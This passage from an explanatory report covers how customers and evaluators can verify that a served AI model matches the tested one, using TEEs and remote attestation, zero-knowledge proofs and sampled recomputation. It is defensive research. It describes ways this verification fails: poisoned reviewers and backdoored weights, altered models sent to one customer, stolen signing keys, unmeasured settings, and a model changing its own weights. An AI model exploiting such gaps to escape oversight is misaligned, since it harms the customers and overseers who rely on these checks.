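Central records would make some attacks much riskier for the attacker. An engineer who retrained Larch at night would leave traces in several systems, and an AI reviewer could compare them far faster than people could. But an insider might also poison the reviewer, much as Bowers and colleagues poisoned safety classifiers. In its goal, Anthropic doesn't mention giving outside evaluators access to the records, and without access they would have to rely on Anthropic's account of them.

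## Proving which model was tested and which is running

A company's server can check the signature on Larch's weights before loading them, but customers must trust the company that it did so and that nobody changed the weights afterwards. Some processors can report what they have loaded in a form that outsiders can check. Cryptographic proofs and repeated calculations can show which weights produced a particular answer.

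### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, is a protected part of a processor. It encrypts its data in memory, so even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read the data or alter it unnoticed. Recent TEEs can protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software they loaded.

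*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains a mechanism that a customer could use to check whether a server is running Larch, as claimed.

1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the system hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware to the program that serves the model. These hashes are called measurements.
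3. The customer's software sends the server a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the measurements, and a public encryption key that the virtual machine has just created. Including the random number prevents the server from reusing an old report.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. If they all match, it encrypts the prompt so that only that virtual machine can read it.

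The expected values are most useful when the company publishes its source code and anyone can rebuild an identical program from it. Outsiders can then compute these values themselves. Otherwise, a match shows only that the server is running the same unknown program as before.

#### Including the weights

The hardware takes these measurements at start-up, but servers usually load the weights from a disk later. A basic attestation therefore covers the code but not the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs for customers, puts the expected hash of the weights into the start-up instructions, which the hardware does measure. The measured software then rejects any data that doesn't match.

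Tinfoil splits the weight file into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until a single 32-byte hash remains. Larch's 140 gigabytes would make about 34 million blocks, and a change to any of them would change the final hash. The operating system checks each block as it reads it, so an intruder gains nothing by altering the disk after a signature check. In Tinfoil's tests, the checks made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer but didn't affect speed once the weights were in the graphics processor (GPU).

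*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which the attested software contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and settings. A loader checks all of them before it starts the model.

### The two links a safety result needs

To apply a safety result to an answer, a customer needs evidence that the weights tested and the weights that produced the answer have the same hash. For Larch, the evaluators would publish a statement giving the test, the score and the hash *H* of the weights they tested. The customer's software would then check that the machine answering its prompts had loaded weights with hash *H*.

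*Attestable Audit* (2026) shows how to prove that the running model is the one that was tested when the weights are secret but the serving software is public. The server hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in the attestation. A separate certificate links that hash to a benchmark score, such as the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its input. Customers can trust the reported hash because they can inspect the program that computed it.

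Each answer can also be signed. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the signed statement links an answer to the weights, inputs and system prompt. *KNOX* (2026) applies a similar method to every model in an automated process, including any that grades the others' work. An evaluator could use this to show that the intended grader produced the scores.

### Attestable Audits

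*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that provides both links, and measures its cost with a prototype. The developer never sees the test questions and the auditor never sees the weights, so neither has to trust the other.

1. Preparation, which is optional: the developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE. The TEE compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed copy.
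2. Audit: a new TEE receives the encrypted model from the developer and the encrypted test from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the attestation. It then publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
3. Use: another TEE retrieves the published statement and loads the model, but stops if the model's hash is wrong. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit score.

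The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with a 16-bit copy running on an ordinary GPU.

| | 4-bit copy in a TEE | 16-bit copy on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.58 |
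| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

By the paper's own prices, inference on an ordinary processor with a TEE cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's reported figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without a TEE. Most of the difference came from the lack of a GPU, since the TEE made the ordinary processor only about 2.2 times as expensive to use. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with suitable GPUs could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

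Schnabl and colleagues say the preparation step would let a developer audit the compressed copy, deploy the full model, and convince others that the audit is a valid approximation. But the signed statement proves where the copy came from, not that it behaves like the original. Some compressed models in Kadadekar's tests lost most of their refusals, so people who use the full model need an audit of the full model.

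Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which supplies both the servers and the attestation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that users can choose which attestation to believe. However, this increases the risk of the weights being stolen, because a flaw in any one TEE could expose them.

### Trials with larger models

GPUs with built-in TEE support have since greatly reduced the overhead of attestation. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the protection also covers the connections between GPUs, so a model doesn't have to fit on one chip, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop by the research group FAR.AI, describes current systems as typically unsuitable for leading models whose weights take up several terabytes.

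In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial with one of Google's closed models. Trask and colleagues published the technical account in November. They loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a TEE with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google's cloud. The non-profit AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set.

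The trial's main purpose was to keep the prompts secret from Google and the weights secret from the evaluators. It provides weaker evidence that the evaluators tested the right model. AVERI knew and accepted that it couldn't inspect proprietary parts of Google's serving software. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, and the evaluators relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation. An evaluator who suspected Google of supplying a different model would still have had to trust Google on all of these points. Trask and colleagues also don't describe a way for customers to check that the public Gemini service uses the same weights as the tested model.

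They suggest that a TEE could stop immediately if a model tried to change its own weights, because the hash would no longer match. A start-up measurement can't detect that change by itself, since the hardware takes the measurement before the change happens. Another program would have to keep checking the weights in memory.

#### Studying a model's internals without taking the weights

To look for hidden behaviour in a closed model, evaluators need access to more than its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluation has to include this access, but developers are reluctant to provide it because someone might steal the weights.

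*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from ICML 2026, proposes an architecture in which a TEE holds the model, a standard interface gives evaluators information about the model's internal activity, and a controlled exit limits what they can take away. The paper describes the TEE technology as ready for production, but the interface is only a design and still has to be built and tested. Limiting what evaluators can take away also leaves them less data to study afterwards if they find something odd.

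Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of this approach on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. It ran the model on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Pour Demain's proposed design would let evaluators record activations, alter them to see how the model responds, and trace which of the model's specialised subnetworks process each token. The available account is *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published by Tinfoil, which supplied the platform.

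The TEE slowed GLM-5.1 by 33% with the interpretability tool attached, compared with about 7% in normal use. The encrypted connection between the main processor and the GPUs causes most of this delay. A model normally runs a long recorded sequence of operations after a single instruction, but the interpretability tool requires a separate instruction for each operation, and each instruction has to cross that connection.

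The tool itself caused a much larger delay. In another set of timings, it increased the running time from 0.45 to 1.57 seconds without a TEE, and adding the TEE increased it to 2.17 seconds. So the TEE's delay is unlikely to be what prevents this kind of evaluation. McCann-Sayles and Verma report no safety findings about GLM-5.1, and the trial doesn't show that a leading developer would agree to the arrangement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

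### Proofs that don't depend on hardware

A developer can instead prove mathematically that certain weights produced an answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this with zkSNARKs, which are short, easily checked zero-knowledge proofs that keep the weights secret.

The developer converts the model's calculations into a list of mathematical constraints. It then runs the evaluation as usual and, for each output, produces a proof that weights with hash *H* generated it from the given input. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score. If a user later doubts an answer, they can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash could have produced it, within a small allowance for rounding.

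Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one can take much longer.

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Part of an image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

The language model took longest even though the image generator has more weights, because the time depends on the number of operations. Each output from a language model is one token, so at 46 minutes per token, a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine, although several machines could work on different tokens at once. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, Larch would need about 25 years per token.

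Proofs have improved greatly since then. Liang and colleagues' 2026 method, described earlier, took 131 seconds for a model 52,000 times as large as this nanoGPT, though that time is only for the operations it covered. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have spent two years narrowing the gap between proving and ordinary inference, and that real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that proofs still slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

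South and colleagues reduce the overhead by giving the user the answer immediately and having the developer produce the proof later, perhaps only after a challenge. This could work well for the defence contractor in the earlier example, which received altered weights while everyone else received the genuine ones. The contractor could challenge the answers it had received, so the provider couldn't pass by behaving honestly towards other customers. But a successful response to a challenge verifies only the challenged answer.

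### Repeating a sample of the answers

Someone with a trusted copy of the tested weights can also rerun some prompts and compare the results with what the service produced. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Rerunning 1% of the requests takes roughly 1% of the computation the service normally uses.

Machines running the same model can give different answers because of rounding, so the checker can't require identical text. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a second cause, the routing of tokens among a model's specialised subnetworks. It also mentions a prototype, presented by Roy Rinberg of Harvard, that deals with such differences.

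One solution is to check each recorded token separately, given the recorded tokens before it. In Yuan and colleagues' example, rounding determined whether "know" or "have" was the more likely word. A checker could accept either word but flag one to which the tested weights give a probability of 0.1%. If the service chooses words at random, it also has to record the random numbers it used so that the checker can repeat the choice.

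This method can detect much rarer substitutions than a customer's statistical tests. Suppose a service handles a million requests and secretly sends 1,000 of them to another model. The chance that a random 1% sample contains none of the 1,000 is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. Because the sample is drawn from all customers' requests, it can also reveal a substitution aimed at one customer. It would still miss a single altered answer 99% of the time.

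The provider must not be able to choose what goes into the log. Otherwise, it could send the contractor an altered answer and record the one Larch would have given. The contractor therefore needs a way to check that the log contains a hash of the answer it received. Gloria Z describes a system in which all traffic passes through a gateway and an auditor picks random messages to recompute. The auditor could do this inside a TEE to avoid exposing users' prompts or the weights.

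The tolerance for rounding also lets an attacker make some small changes undetected. Recomputing the outputs for ordinary prompts would probably not have revealed Tanveer's small edit to Phi-2, but a hash check would have.

### What two commercial services attest

The AI company Cohere offers an encrypted service, Model Vault Encrypted, which is in beta. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* lists what the service measures: the firmware, the operating system kernel, the inference software, the rules for which programs may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains each field in the attestation results, and none of them is a hash of the weights.

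Cohere's documentation clearly establishes that attestation covers the code. *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* also states that any change to "the vault image, model, or configuration" changes the measurements, so attestation may cover the weights indirectly, but Cohere doesn't explain how. Customers have only this general statement about the weights, with no documented hash to compare with that of the model used in a safety test.

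Tinfoil's attestation covers the weights, using the method described earlier. Anyone can download the same version of a public model, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. For a private model, customers can confirm only that the weights haven't changed, unless an evaluator has published the hash of the version it tested.

Even with Tinfoil, passing the automatic check doesn't prove that an answer came from the weights used in a particular safety test. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, requests go through a router, which accepts a model's server if it matches the latest signed release. If Tinfoil released new weights under the same model name, the router would accept them. The change would leave a public record, but a customer relying on an older test would have to compare the hashes to learn that the test no longer applied.

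Both descriptions come from the sellers, but Tinfoil publishes the code for its security-critical components, so outsiders can check much of what it says. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft Azure has a similar service with a public list of approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

For the leading closed models, this kind of evidence is mostly still planned. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes attestation as proof that a TEE is running the expected code. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has also committed to building a prototype that signs answers to tie them to specific weights. These signatures would link a user's session to a weight hash, and Anthropic could also use them to detect insider tampering.

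### Attacks on TEEs and gaps in what they measure

TEE designers were mainly concerned with attackers who control a machine's software. Someone with physical access can also, for example, place a device between the processor and its memory to observe or manipulate the data passing between them. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2025 attack that makes two memory addresses refer to the same location. Gloria Z thinks a government with access to the machines could relatively easily extract secret keys by watching the memory connection and exploiting patterns in the encryption.

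An attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could produce a valid attestation for any weights. A server could then run an altered copy of Larch and report the tested copy's hash, and the customer's checks would all succeed.

The remaining risks listed in Cohere's *Security Model* include attacks that need deep physical access and attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar clues. Locked cages, cameras and enclosures that reveal tampering make physical attacks harder, but they are less convincing when the company under suspicion owns the building. A developer could address this by running its model on another company's servers, so that cheating would need that company's help. TEEs therefore give much stronger assurance against a provider that wants to save money than against a state that controls the data centre.

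Customers also have to trust the chip maker. Anyone who controls the maker's certification keys can certify a fake chip as genuine, and outsiders can't inspect most of the hardware or its lowest-level software. Trask and colleagues reply that this software is the same for every customer, so a cloud provider can't use it to target one of them. That doesn't protect customers from a dishonest chip maker. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan are easier to inspect, although Gloria Z notes that the manufacturing process is still opaque.

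Even an uncompromised chip can produce a misleading attestation if it doesn't measure everything that matters. An unmeasured setting, for example, could change the model's behaviour without changing the attestation. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a TEE-based AI system for WhatsApp, and Gloria Z reports that the audit emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities.

System prompts and filters are a common example, because providers change them often and may run them on separate machines. Designs that sign the system prompt solve part of this problem. For Claude Fable 5, a complete attestation would have to cover the classifiers, the router, the main model, and the older model that answers flagged requests. Every change to a filter would then produce a new measurement, which would be inconvenient for the provider but would show customers when a test of the whole service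 had gone out of date.

Attestation also can't show that a company has no other copies in use. A server's owner can start a second protected virtual machine with a different model, and the first machine's attestation will still be accurate. A customer who checks its own session is safe from this. But if Larch's developer promises that every copy available to staff, contractors and customers has the tested weights and filters, attestations from only some servers don't prove it. The developer would also need a complete list of its servers, which outsiders could compare with the data centre's power use and network traffic.

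### Which assumptions attestation secures

| Assumption | What attestation can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A particular session uses the tested weights and any settings that the system measures | Unmeasured settings, servers that nobody checks, compromised or dishonest hardware |
| Tools | The declared test program, questions and grader produced the score | Whether the grader was poisoned or the test program contains mistakes |
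| Origin | Nothing from the finished weights alone, though attested training machines could support a training record | Poisoned data and any tampering before the test |
| Coverage | Nothing directly, though keeping the questions secret stops the developer from training on them | Whether the questions represent real use |

Attestation, like a signature or a hash check, can't detect a backdoor that came from poisoned training data. If Larch had one, the contractor would receive insecure code with a valid certificate. A zero-knowledge proof or a repeated calculation would only confirm that the code came from the tested weights.

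The certificates would become useful if someone later discovered the backdoor. If the contractor had kept a signed statement for each answer, it could identify all the code that came from weights with hash *H* and review it for security flaws.
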